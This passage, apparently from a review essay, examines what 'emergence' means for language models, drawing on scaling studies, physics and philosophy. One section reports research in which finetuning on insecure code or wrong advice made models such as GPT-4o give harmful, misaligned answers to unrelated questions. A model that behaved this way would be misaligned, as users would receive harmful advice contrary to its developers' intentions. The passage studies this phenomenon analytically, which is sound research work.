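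Researchers have since begun to measure this distance. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study of the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The study compared the probabilities the models gave to their outputs with how often related phrases occurred together in that text. The correlation grew with model size for trivia questions but shrank for translation and school mathematics. The method counts overlapping phrases, so it can't prove that no training text helped, but it does show for which tasks the models rely heavily on close matches.

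### Subtracting the prompt

Berti and colleagues summarise a narrower definition that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts an ability as emergent only if neither in-context learning nor instruction tuning explains it, so a model has to show the ability without solved examples in the prompt or further training on instructions. Across 22 tasks and four model families, performance under these conditions was barely above chance, except on a quiz about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

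This separates what a model does unaided from what the prompt contributes. It also reverses Bommasani and colleagues' usage, because in-context learning, their prime example of emergence, now explains why other abilities are not emergent. In-context learning itself remains unexplained.

Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still matter, given the high scores of later models such as OpenAI's o3. Those scores don't count against the definition, because developers train such models extensively after pretraining, and Lu and colleagues would exclude whatever instruction tuning contributed. The more serious drawback is that the definition applies only to pretraining, while three of the best-known recent uses of "emergent" concern what happens afterwards.

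### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if its behavior conflicts with its developers' intentions, for example if it gives harmful advice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

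Other teams have found the effect with many kinds of data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports it after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on harmless but outdated bird classifications unexpectedly changed the identity that a model seemed to adopt.

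The claim of emergent misalignment compares a model before and after finetuning, and doesn't involve scale or sharpness. The label would apply just as well if every smaller model reacted in the same way. The claim isn't really about an ability either. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, got harmful answers from an ordinary Qwen chat model simply by instructing it to be evil. Finetuning on insecure code changes how a model behaves when it has no such instruction.

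Li and colleagues argue that the effect should not be called unexpected. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before finetuning, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on each prompt and measured their distance from its average activations on the planned training examples. After finetuning, the model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts with a smaller distance. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before finetuning.

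This is good evidence that the misalignment spreads unevenly and depends on the data. The format of the data matters too. When the team rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the effect fell by about half on average. But the correlation is less impressive as a forecast. The team reported the layer of the network where it was strongest, which they could identify only after seeing the results, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. And a developer can't use a ranking of prompts to predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

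*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies the word "emergent" more carefully. A finetuned model's raw safety score combines bad behaviour that the model already had, bad behaviour of the kind it was trained on, and "genuine emergence" beyond these. The benchmark therefore measures the change from the original model and compares it with the change in a model finetuned on matched harmless data. A model that writes more insecure code after training on insecure code shows ordinary generalisation. But if the training also makes it praise tyrants, and training on secure code does not, the model has gained a behaviour that the finetuning examples did not contain.

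### Emergent introspection

Language models often talk about their own thoughts, but they may just be imitating the human writing they have read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test that imitation alone should not pass. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents dust. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it noticed the injection before writing "dust" and then named the concept correctly.

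Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The injected word never appears in the prompt, so the model can't get the correct answer from a remembered text. This avoids much of the problem with test-like data that Rogers and Luccioni raise, although training could still have taught the model a more general skill that it uses here.

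Scale has a minor role in this claim. The two most capable models did best, and Lindsey suggests that introspection may improve as models do, but he found no strong link between introspection and capability among the other models. He does not claim that there was a sudden jump. Training after pretraining mattered more, because models that had only been pretrained had no net success.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies the training stage at which the ability appeared in OLMo-3.1-32B, a model whose developers published versions from each stage. The model could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one after pretraining or after supervised finetuning (training on example answers). It first distinguished them after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Its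 detection rate was then about 10 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate.

In further experiments, preference training on any single subject area produced the ability to some extent, and leaving out any one area did not remove it. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it. So the ability seems to be a by-product of training for something else, but the phrase "nobody trained for it" leaves out the researchers' finding that it depends on a particular kind of training.

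### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The company rewarded only correct final answers and a set format that put the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. It used no worked examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek calls these behaviours emergent because it rewarded results without teaching the model how to reason.

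DeepSeek reports a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" when reconsidering a step, and calls this an "aha moment". Accuracy and response length also jumped at training step 8,200, but DeepSeek attributes that to its decision to double the maximum answer length. Model size was fixed throughout, so these results don't show the effect of scale.

Reflection probably did not first appear during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3-Base answered 500 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. Its answers already contained a fair amount of self-reflection, including "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists several other studies that found self-correction in models before reinforcement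 learning. It also mentions a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with around a trillion parameters, but that report does not give the base model's rate of reflective words. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the behaviour was new or had only become more common.

### What does "trained for" mean?

People use "trained for" to refer to what the developers wanted, what the data contained or what the training procedure rewarded. The same ability can count as trained for in one of these senses but not in another.

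| | Did the developers aim for it? | Did the training data contain it? | Did training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning in GPT-3 | Yes | Yes, in texts that repeat a task | Yes, through lower loss |
| Misalignment from insecure code | Not in the first experiment | Not in the finetuning data | Not directly |
| Detecting injected concepts | No | No known examples | Not directly |
| Reflection in R1-Zero | They left the method open | The base model already reflected | When it led to right answers |

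If a model counts as trained for every ability that its training rewards, hardly any text-based ability of a pretrained model is emergent. Next-token prediction rewards a model for adding correctly whenever a sum appears in the text, and for translating correctly whenever a translation appears. One could instead count only the developers' general goal of predicting text, but then every specific ability is emergent, including spelling.

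Reinforcement learning on outcomes creates a similar problem. If reflection helped R1-Zero find correct answers, as DeepSeek believes, then training rewarded reflection, even though nobody had asked for it. Calling it emergent then means only that training produced the method without anyone specifying it, which Bommasani and colleagues regard as true of machine learning since the 1990s. If reflection did not help, the reward doesn't explain why it became more common.

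Developers' intentions are no more stable as a criterion. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, but the teams that repeated the experiment were trying to produce it. If "emergent" required an unintended result, their models would not be emergently misaligned, even where they used the same data and method. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a small added component to detect injections raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training. Under the same requirement, an ability that was emergent in the original model would stop being emergent once someone deliberately made it stronger.

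The data give the firmest basis of the three, as long as the stage of training is named. The 6,000 coding examples used for finetuning contained no misaligned answers to everyday questions, which anyone with the dataset can check. GPT-4o's pretraining text almost certainly did contain such answers, since it would have included plenty of villains. Researchers can therefore test whether a behavior was in the finetuning data, but "not trained for" could be true or false of the same model, depending on which stage is meant.

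## What does emergence mean in physics and philosophy, and does that fit language models?

Researchers who call a language model's ability emergent usually compare the model with smaller models, earlier versions of itself, or what its developers trained it to do. Physicists and philosophers more often compare a whole with its parts. Wei and colleagues connect the two traditions by tracing their definition to a 1972 essay about physics.

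### "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that scientists outside particle physics also study fundamental things. He accepted reductionism, the idea that everything, including living things and minds, obeys the same basic laws. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knew those laws could work out from them what the world contains. For example, physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every basic law they needed.

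His main example is a series of molecules. Ammonia consists of three hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom, which form a pyramid with the negatively charged nitrogen at the top. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out. The only state that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of the two pyramids. Each pyramid has a negative end, but the mixture has none and is as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. The heavier and larger the molecule, the less often its atoms change places.

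| Molecule | Atoms | How often it turns inside out |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 4 | About 30 billion times a second |
| Hydrogen phosphide (twice as heavy) | 4 | About a tenth as often |
| Phosphorus trifluoride (heavier still) | 4 | Too rarely for anyone to have measured |
| Sugar | About 40 | Never |

Sugar molecules made by living things all spiral in the same direction and stay that way, although the laws of motion favour neither direction. Physicists call this broken symmetry. The laws still hold, but a chemist describing sugar has to treat its handedness as fixed, which would make no sense for a molecule that turns inside out billions of times a second. Anderson thought the same happens at every level of science. Chemistry, cell biology and psychology each need their own concepts and laws, and finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws of the level below.

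Anderson's "More Is Different" doesn't use the word "emergence", and it doesn't require new properties to appear suddenly or be surprising. Anderson writes that a crystal displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", and that phase transitions are mathematically sharp in infinitely large systems. But the rate at which molecules turn inside out falls step by step along his series of examples. He also points out that people deduced the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century without any complicated reasoning, and that surprise depends on the observer. He suggests that an intelligent being made of gas might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium.

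### From molecules to models

Fifty years later, Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied the idea to AI. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that result from quantitative increases in scale, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. His examples of emergence include uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but starts a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely together. Ten thousand cars might get through a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 might need more than an hour. Nearly everyone in small populations had to farm or hunt, but as populations grew, many people could specialise. That change was gradual, so emergence in Steinhardt's sense does not have to be sudden.

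His first example from AI is data storage. Someone proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. During the 1980s the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 to about $9,000, which made it practical for a program to learn from millions of sentences. His other examples are deep neural networks, few-shot learning, and "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. He dated the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends in AI would break more and more often. Four examples he chose himself are weak evidence for that, and he acknowledged that his selection might be biased towards recent events.

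Wei and colleagues narrowed Steinhardt's definition to language models. In their version, the quantity is the model's scale, and the qualitative change is going from lacking an ability to having it. They also dropped Steinhardt's distinction between emergence and phase transitions, and used "phase transition" for the qualitative change itself.

Anderson compared large molecules with small ones, and matter with the particles it consists of. The 2022 definition keeps only the comparison of sizes, since a small language model is not part of a large one as a water molecule is part of a puddle. The definition also drops the need for new concepts. Testers can describe a model that gets 80% of its sums right without a new concept, because they already know what addition is. Krakauer and colleagues, by contrast, take "more is different" to mean that a few new variables can replace many detailed ones.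 Anderson could also explain why sugar keeps its handedness, whereas Wei and colleagues say that there are few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do.

In exchange, machine-learning researchers got a definition they could test. Anyone with access to a series of models can check which of them score above chance, which is easier to settle than whether a science needs a new concept.

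### Could an ability be strongly emergent?

In 1875, the English writer George Henry Lewes called an effect "emergent" if one cannot trace what each cause contributed to it, as one can when two forces add up. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the British emergentists were the first to build a comprehensive philosophy around the idea. One of them, C. D. Broad, thought there must be "trans-ordinal laws" that connect one level of nature with another.

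Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. One of his reasons is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red.

The abilities of a language model do not meet this condition. Suppose someone has a list of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and knows what each layer does to the numbers it receives. Given enough time and paper, this person could calculate the probability of every possible next token after any prompt, and therefore the model's score on any test. The score follows from the parameters by arithmetic, with no need for an extra law of nature. (If the model were conscious, that might be strongly emergent, but its test scores would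 be deducible all the same.)

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe a general difficulty for strong emergence. A correct theory of the parts should predict what the parts do together, so if the prediction is wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete. Someone who believes that consciousness is strongly emergent can reply that physics may be incomplete when it comes to brains. That reply hardly works for language models, because engineers chose the rules that the artificial neurons follow. This is why almost nobody claims that their abilities are strongly emergent.

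### Derivable only by simulation

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no apparent use to scientists. He proposed a weaker notion for the sciences of complexity, among which he included connectionist modelling, an older name for neural network research. His definition concerns systems of many small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly.

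His example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 250,000 cells further along the diagonal after a million steps, and nobody has to run the game to know that. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off gliders and debris in all directions. As far as Bedau knew, one could find out whether it grows forever only by running the game. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

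Bedau meant weak emergence to be independent of what people happen to know. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate the R pentomino, because no shorter derivation exists. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a criterion about what can be derived still concerns our knowledge of a system rather than the system itself.

Bedau's criterion can apply to a language model in two ways. The process to simulate can be the calculation of a single answer. The parameters are then part of the rule, the prompt is the starting condition, and the way to find out whether GPT-3 will add 347 and 285 correctly is to run it. The process can also be training, which starts from random parameters and has the training algorithm as its rule. In that case, the way to find out whether a network will learn to add is to train it.

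Some networks do have a shortcut. Suppose that each of a hundred layers only multiplies its input by a matrix. The output for an input $x$ is then

$$W_{100}\cdots W_2W_1x = Wx$$

where $W$ is the product of all hundred matrices. One can work out $W$ in advance and skip the layers. As Havlík explains, real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which stops them from merging into one.

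Nobody knows a general shortcut for ordinary networks of any size, so nearly everything they do seems to be weakly emergent. That includes answering trivia questions, an ability that improved smoothly across the GPT-3 models. It also includes failures, since when the 6.7-billion-parameter model gets a sum wrong, the only known way to derive that answer is to run the model. Bedau might not mind, because he thinks that weak emergence is common in all complex systems and that this is what makes it interesting. But the criterion cannot pick out the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, because it covers failing to add as well as being able to add.

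An ability could stop being weakly emergent because researchers came to understand it. Suppose a network always adds correctly, and somebody proves from its parameters that it uses the column method taught in schools. We could then work out its answer to any sum by hand, without going through the network's own calculations. Addition would no longer be weakly emergent in that network, but the erratic mistakes of a worse network still would be.

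An ability can be weakly emergent and still be predictable. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance from a trend in smaller models, not from the training algorithm.

### Unexpected to whom?

Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence", but for him a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Gliders qualify, because few people would guess from the rules of the Game of Life that anything would travel across the grid. In notes he wrote as a graduate student in 1990 and attached to the 2002 text, he concluded that "Emergence is a psychological property." Whether a property counts as emergent depends partly on how interesting an observer finds it and how hard it is for that observer to deduce.

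Two observers can therefore disagree about whether an ability is emergent. Someone who knows only how an artificial neuron works would not expect a large number of them to answer trivia questions or add. Someone who has also seen the scores of the smaller GPT-3 models would expect the largest one to be good at trivia, but not at addition. For the first observer, almost every useful thing a neural network does is emergent. Chalmers's definition fits this observer better, since it refers to low-level principles and not to smaller systems.

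In the same notes, Chalmers tried out a definition that relies less on surprise, in which emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. He wanted it to include neural networks but exclude programs written in COBOL, an old business programming language. A COBOL program's basic operations are also simple, but its complex behaviour comes from the complex structure that a programmer gave it.

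Language models are hard to place under this definition. Their architecture is fairly simple, since it mostly repeats the same kind of layer. But a trained model contains billions of numbers that determine how strongly its neurons affect one another. If those numbers count as part of how the neurons are combined, a language model is organised in a more complicated way than any COBOL program. One could instead look at the untrained network and the training algorithm, which are both simple, but the trained model also depends on the training text, which is complicated.

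### Novel and robust behaviour

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to a comparison class. It is novel if it has features the comparison class lacks, or that one cannot define in terms of that class. It is robust if it stays the same under different choices of the comparison class or assumptions about it. He grants that this leaves room for subjective judgement, for instance about which features are striking.

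Butterfield rejects the common view that a phenomenon is emergent only if one cannot reduce it to something more basic. By reduction he means deduction with the help of definitions:

$$T_b \;\&\; D \Rightarrow T_t$$

$T_b$ is the more detailed theory, $T_t$ is the less detailed one, and $D$ is a set of definitions that express the terms of $T_t$ in the vocabulary of $T_b$. Although a valid deduction adds no new content, Butterfield's companion paper, *Less is Different* (2011), argues that the deduced behaviour can still be novel when some number in the detailed theory, such as the number of parts, goes to infinity.

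One of his examples is a roulette wheel, which he takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Suppose the wheel is biased, so that the probability density of the ball stopping at position $x$ is $2x$, where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 around the wheel. The wheel has $N$ red and $N$ black sectors of equal size, which alternate, starting with red. The probability of red is then

$$P(\text{red}) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\int_{2k/2N}^{(2k+1)/2N} 2x\,dx = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4N}$$

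With one sector of each colour, red comes up 25% of the time. With 18 of each, as on a real wheel without the zero, it comes up 48.6% of the time, and the probability approaches one half as $N$ grows. A different bias would change the values for small $N$ but not the limit, as long as the density is reasonably smooth. The even odds are novel, because the ball favours one side of the wheel, and robust, because they do not depend on the details of the bias, yet they follow from a simple calculation. They are exactly even only in the limit, but they are already close with 18 sectors of each colour, and Butterfield holds that this weaker emergence in finite systems is the kind that physically exists.

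His definition can fit both traditions because the comparison class can be either neurons or smaller models. GPT-3's trivia answers and its addition are both novel compared with single neurons, but only its addition is novel compared with the smaller GPT-3 models.

The 2022 definition does not require robustness. One way to apply that criterion is to ask whether an ability still emerges with a different series of models, a different version of the test or a different random seed. Arithmetic does fairly well when the model series changes. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues show near-zero scores followed by a jump for both GPT-3 and LaMDA, although LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters. TruthfulQA does badly when the test version changes, since Wei and colleagues classified its two versions differently. The small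 networks that Zhao and colleagues trained would fail the random seed check at many sizes, because their success depended on the seed.

Butterfield doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning, and he accepts Bedau's definition as legitimate alongside his own.

### A level that runs on its own

Carroll and Parola try to define emergence without relying on surprise or novelty. They start from two descriptions of one system, a detailed one with states $a$ and a summary with states $b$. A map $\Phi$ turns each detailed state into its summary. Each description has a rule for how states change over time, $E_\alpha$ for the detailed states and $E_\beta$ for the summaries. The summary level emerges from the detailed level if, at least approximately,

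$$\Phi(E_\alpha(a)) = E_\beta(\Phi(a))$$

In other words, letting the detailed system run and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then applying the rule for summaries. For example, an astronomer can predict the Earth's orbit using the position and momentum of its centre of mass in place of the states of all its particles. Most ways of discarding information would make prediction impossible, so it is significant when a system has one that doesn't.

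Carroll and Parola then sort cases by how the two levels are related.

| Type | How the levels are related | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The detailed level need not consist of parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each large-scale thing consists of a local group of parts, and a short formula connects them | The pressure of a fluid |
| 1b | As in 1a, but no short formula exists | Gliders in the Game of Life |
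| 2 | Large-scale things depend on parts spread across the system | Mental states, international treaties |
| 3 | The large-scale level has variables that the parts do not determine | Consciousness, according to some theories |

The distinction between types 1a and 1b replaces surprise. It depends on the length of the shortest computer program that could carry out the map $\Phi$, a length that is the same for every observer. Type 3 is close to strong emergence, and the other types are kinds of weak emergence.

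A language model's abilities cannot be Type 3, because its parameters and input determine everything it does, apart from any random choices in picking tokens. Type 2 looks more plausible. Havlík describes a network's ability to recognise cats as spread across its weights, with no single neuron or layer responsible for it.

A test score does not meet Carroll and Parola's basic requirement that the state of the summary level be enough to predict its next state. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with puzzles in an invented programming language, someone who knew only that the model's success rate was near zero could not have told whether the sharp rise was 400 training steps away or about to begin. The success rate leaves out whatever was changing in the network during those steps. A scaling curve fits the requirement even less well, because each point on it is a different model, not a later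 state of the same one.

One could relax the test and require only that a few large-scale quantities predict another. Pretraining loss meets this requirement better than most test scores do, because one can predict it from a model's size and the amount of training text without knowing any individual parameter. Havlík quotes researchers who compared the scaling laws for loss with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. In this respect, the smooth fall of loss is closer to what physicists call emergent than a sudden jump in addition scores is, although machine-learning researchers usually contrast it with emergence.

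### Do small networks have emergent abilities too?

Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are emergent in the same sense as other phenomena in complex systems. Each artificial neuron does simple, well-understood arithmetic, but the neurons affect one another in nonlinear ways, so small differences can have large effects. He cites an experiment in which changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had the same effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. In his view, nobody can predict the whole network's abilities from the behaviour of single neurons. One has to train the network to find out, which he compares to Bedau's simulation.

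He concludes that scale is only one cause of emergence. Definitions based on scale, sharpness or the lack of explicit training each describe something that often accompanies emergence, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as rivals. Some of his wording suggests strong emergence, as when he calls the level of neurons and the level of abilities "symmetrically irreducible". But he also says that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic and that there is nothing mystical about emergence, which fits weak emergence better.

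The experiment with the tiny change shows that two networks with almost identical starting points can end up as different from each other as two with unrelated starting points, but it doesn't show that their abilities will differ much. In the Pythia models, runs with different seeds mostly reached similar benchmark scores. A network's details can be unpredictable even if its overall performance is predictable, just as one can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

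Havlík also criticises Lu and colleagues for not counting an ability as emergent if it depends on solved examples in the prompt. He argues that the examples and the question are both just patterns of input to the network, so there is no reason to attribute what the network does to the examples. He is right that the network produces the answer with or without examples. But a tester can remove the examples and see whether the ability remains, which is the difference Lu and colleagues wanted to measure.

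Rogers and Luccioni raise a more basic objection, which is that emergence in this sense fits small networks just as well as large ones. A network of three neurons is enough to illustrate it. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The task is "exclusive or", which means that the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1. No single neuron of this kind can do it, but three can. Writing $[\ldots]$ for 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't, the network is

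$$h_1 = [x_1 + x_2 \ge 1], \qquad h_2 = [x_1 + x_2 \ge 2], \qquad y = [h_1 - h_2 \ge 1]$$

The neuron $h_1$ is active when at least one input is 1, $h_2$ when both are, and $y$ when $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not.

A network that computes "exclusive or" can do something that none of its parts can, and that is enough for emergence on McKenzie's definition. Chalmers rejects such a definition as too broad, because it would give emergent properties to filing cabinets and decks of cards as well as to "exclusive or". Bedau's criterion is stricter and excludes this network, because it is easy to see what the network will do. But the criterion would still include many trained networks that are tiny by today's standards, since nobody can derive their behaviour without running them.

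Havlík's claim is about neural networks in general, so this objection doesn't refute it. The objection does count against anyone who cites complex-systems theory to show that large language models are special. The smallest GPT-3 model could hardly add, but it answered some trivia questions correctly, and no single neuron in it could have answered any. If emergence is a relation between a network and its neurons, that model had emergent abilities too. OpenAI could not have learned from comparing that model with its neurons that a model 1,400 times as large would be able to add.

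## Is the appearance of an ability a phase transition?

Wei and colleagues call the change from lacking an ability to having it a phase transition. Physicists use the term more strictly. They don't call a change a phase transition just because its curve is steep, and some phase transitions in physics involve no jump.

### What physicists require

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is the one they vary, such as temperature. The order parameter measures how much of a particular kind of structure has formed. In iron, this is the magnetisation, which is large when most of the atoms' magnetic fields point the same way and zero when they point in random directions. The transition happens at a critical value of the control parameter, which for iron is 770 °C.

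At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at sea level, it becomes about 1,600 times less dense, and liquid and steam exist side by side during the change. At a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. As iron heats up, its magnetisation falls faster and faster until it reaches zero at 770 °C and stays there, so the curve has a kink at that temperature.

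The type of phase transition matters for the dispute about metrics. If a finer metric turns a jump into a smooth rise, that counts against a first-order transition but not against a continuous one. A scaling curve with only four or eight points would not show the kink of a continuous transition.

Strictly speaking, jumps and kinks exist only in infinitely large systems. In a finite piece of iron, the kink is slightly rounded. Ten grams of iron contain about 10²³ atoms, so the rounding is too small to measure, but it would be obvious in a system with a few hundred parts. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) showed that in models of small networks in the brain's cortex, transitions must exist in infinite arrays but may not exist in finite ones. The temporary behaviour of a finite network can still change in kind at critical parameter values.

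### Random graphs

A single equation describes the phase transition in a random graph. The graph has $n$ nodes, and each pair is linked with probability $c/n$. The control parameter is $c$, which is approximately the average number of links per node. The order parameter is $S$, the share of nodes in the giant component, a connected group that contains a fixed fraction of the graph however large $n$ becomes.

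A node is outside the giant component only if it has no link to any node inside it. The chance that a given other node is inside and has a link to it is $cS/n$. For large $n$, therefore,

$$1 - S = \left(1 - \frac{cS}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-cS}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

$S = 0$ always solves this equation, and up to $c = 1$ it is the only solution. Above $c = 1$ there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the giant component.

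| Average degree $c$ | Share of nodes in the giant component $S$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |

Just above the critical point, $S$ is close to $2(c-1)$. The transition is continuous because $S$ grows from zero without a jump, although its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 2 at the critical point.

In a finite graph, the kink is rounded over a range of $c$ that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, from about 0.1 for a thousand nodes to 0.01 for a million and 0.001 for a billion. This suggests a way to distinguish a phase transition from a merely steep curve, whose width doesn't shrink as the system grows. One repeats the experiment with larger and larger systems and checks whether the change gets narrower and settles at one critical value.

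### From search problems to language models

The analogy between computation and phase transitions is older than language models. Wei and colleagues took the term "phase transition" from a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes that paper as a study of programs that search for solutions satisfying a set of constraints. Such programs show sharp thresholds, and problems are hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones.

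Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*, places the hard problems at a critical ratio of constraints to variables. In an exam timetable, for example, the variables are the exam times and the constraints are the pairs of exams that must not clash. The hard cases lie between having so few constraints per exam that almost any timetable works and having so many that it quickly becomes clear none does.

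Researchers can keep the ratio of constraints to variables fixed while increasing the number of variables, so they can run the same test as for random graphs. They can't do this with a plot of scores against model size, because size is already the control parameter and there is no other quantity to increase while size stays fixed.

Krakauer and colleagues name two other differences between jumps in test scores and physical phase transitions. First, it's unclear whether language models' abilities have distinct phases, especially since some jumps become continuous improvement under another metric. Continuous improvement is weak evidence against phases, since continuous transitions exist. A more informative test is whether models fall into separate groups. Zhao and colleagues found that small networks of the same size often do, with some able to add long numbers and others mostly unable to.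 A finite system near a first-order transition shows the same pattern, because it can be in either phase.

The other difference is that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a large body of interdependent text, the changing parameters of a network in training, or both. Temperature summarises an enormous number of molecules well, since two glasses of water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike. Training compute is a much worse summary. PaLM 62B and GPT-3 used almost the same amount, yet PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 did not, so no critical amount of compute for those tasks could hold for both models.

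Hong and Hong also cite a review by Bahri and colleagues, who point out that training happens far from thermal equilibrium. They consider "phase transition" a metaphor when applied to deep learning. This objection is less serious, because a random graph has no temperature or energy either, yet it has an exact phase transition.

### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to supply the missing order parameter. They call a capability emergent along an axis, such as the amount of data or the number of parameters, if it meets three conditions:

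- Performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The model learns a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and nonlinear progress on the capability goes together with learning that structure.

The order parameter then measures the structure, such as how often a model's sentences are grammatical. Lubana and colleagues think many continuous metrics are useless for this purpose because they ignore the structure of the task. If the right answer is 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance gives them the same score, although 22 is much closer.

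They trained a GPT-style network on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and other rules determine which words fit together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. Each entity has a random 15% of the properties in its class. In most training examples, the task was to write any valid sentence. In the rest, it was to unscramble a sentence or write one containing given words. The network received new sentences at every step, so more steps meant more data.

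The network started writing grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, the share of its sentences in which subject, verb and object fitted together rose from almost zero to 100%. Soon afterwards, it also became much better at unscrambling sentences and using given words. Its choice of descriptive words remained just above 10% correct, about what guessing among ten classes would produce. After roughly 10,000 steps, this score also began to climb, eventually reaching 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorised pairs of entities and descriptions could account for 20% at most, so the network must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

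Their percolation model explains this last improvement. (Percolation is the formation of a giant component as one adds links.) Suppose the training data show that a man can walk and be stoic, that a lawyer can walk, and that a telephone can ring. With rows for man, lawyer and telephone, and columns for walk, stoic and ring, the data form the matrix $D$:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad DD^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

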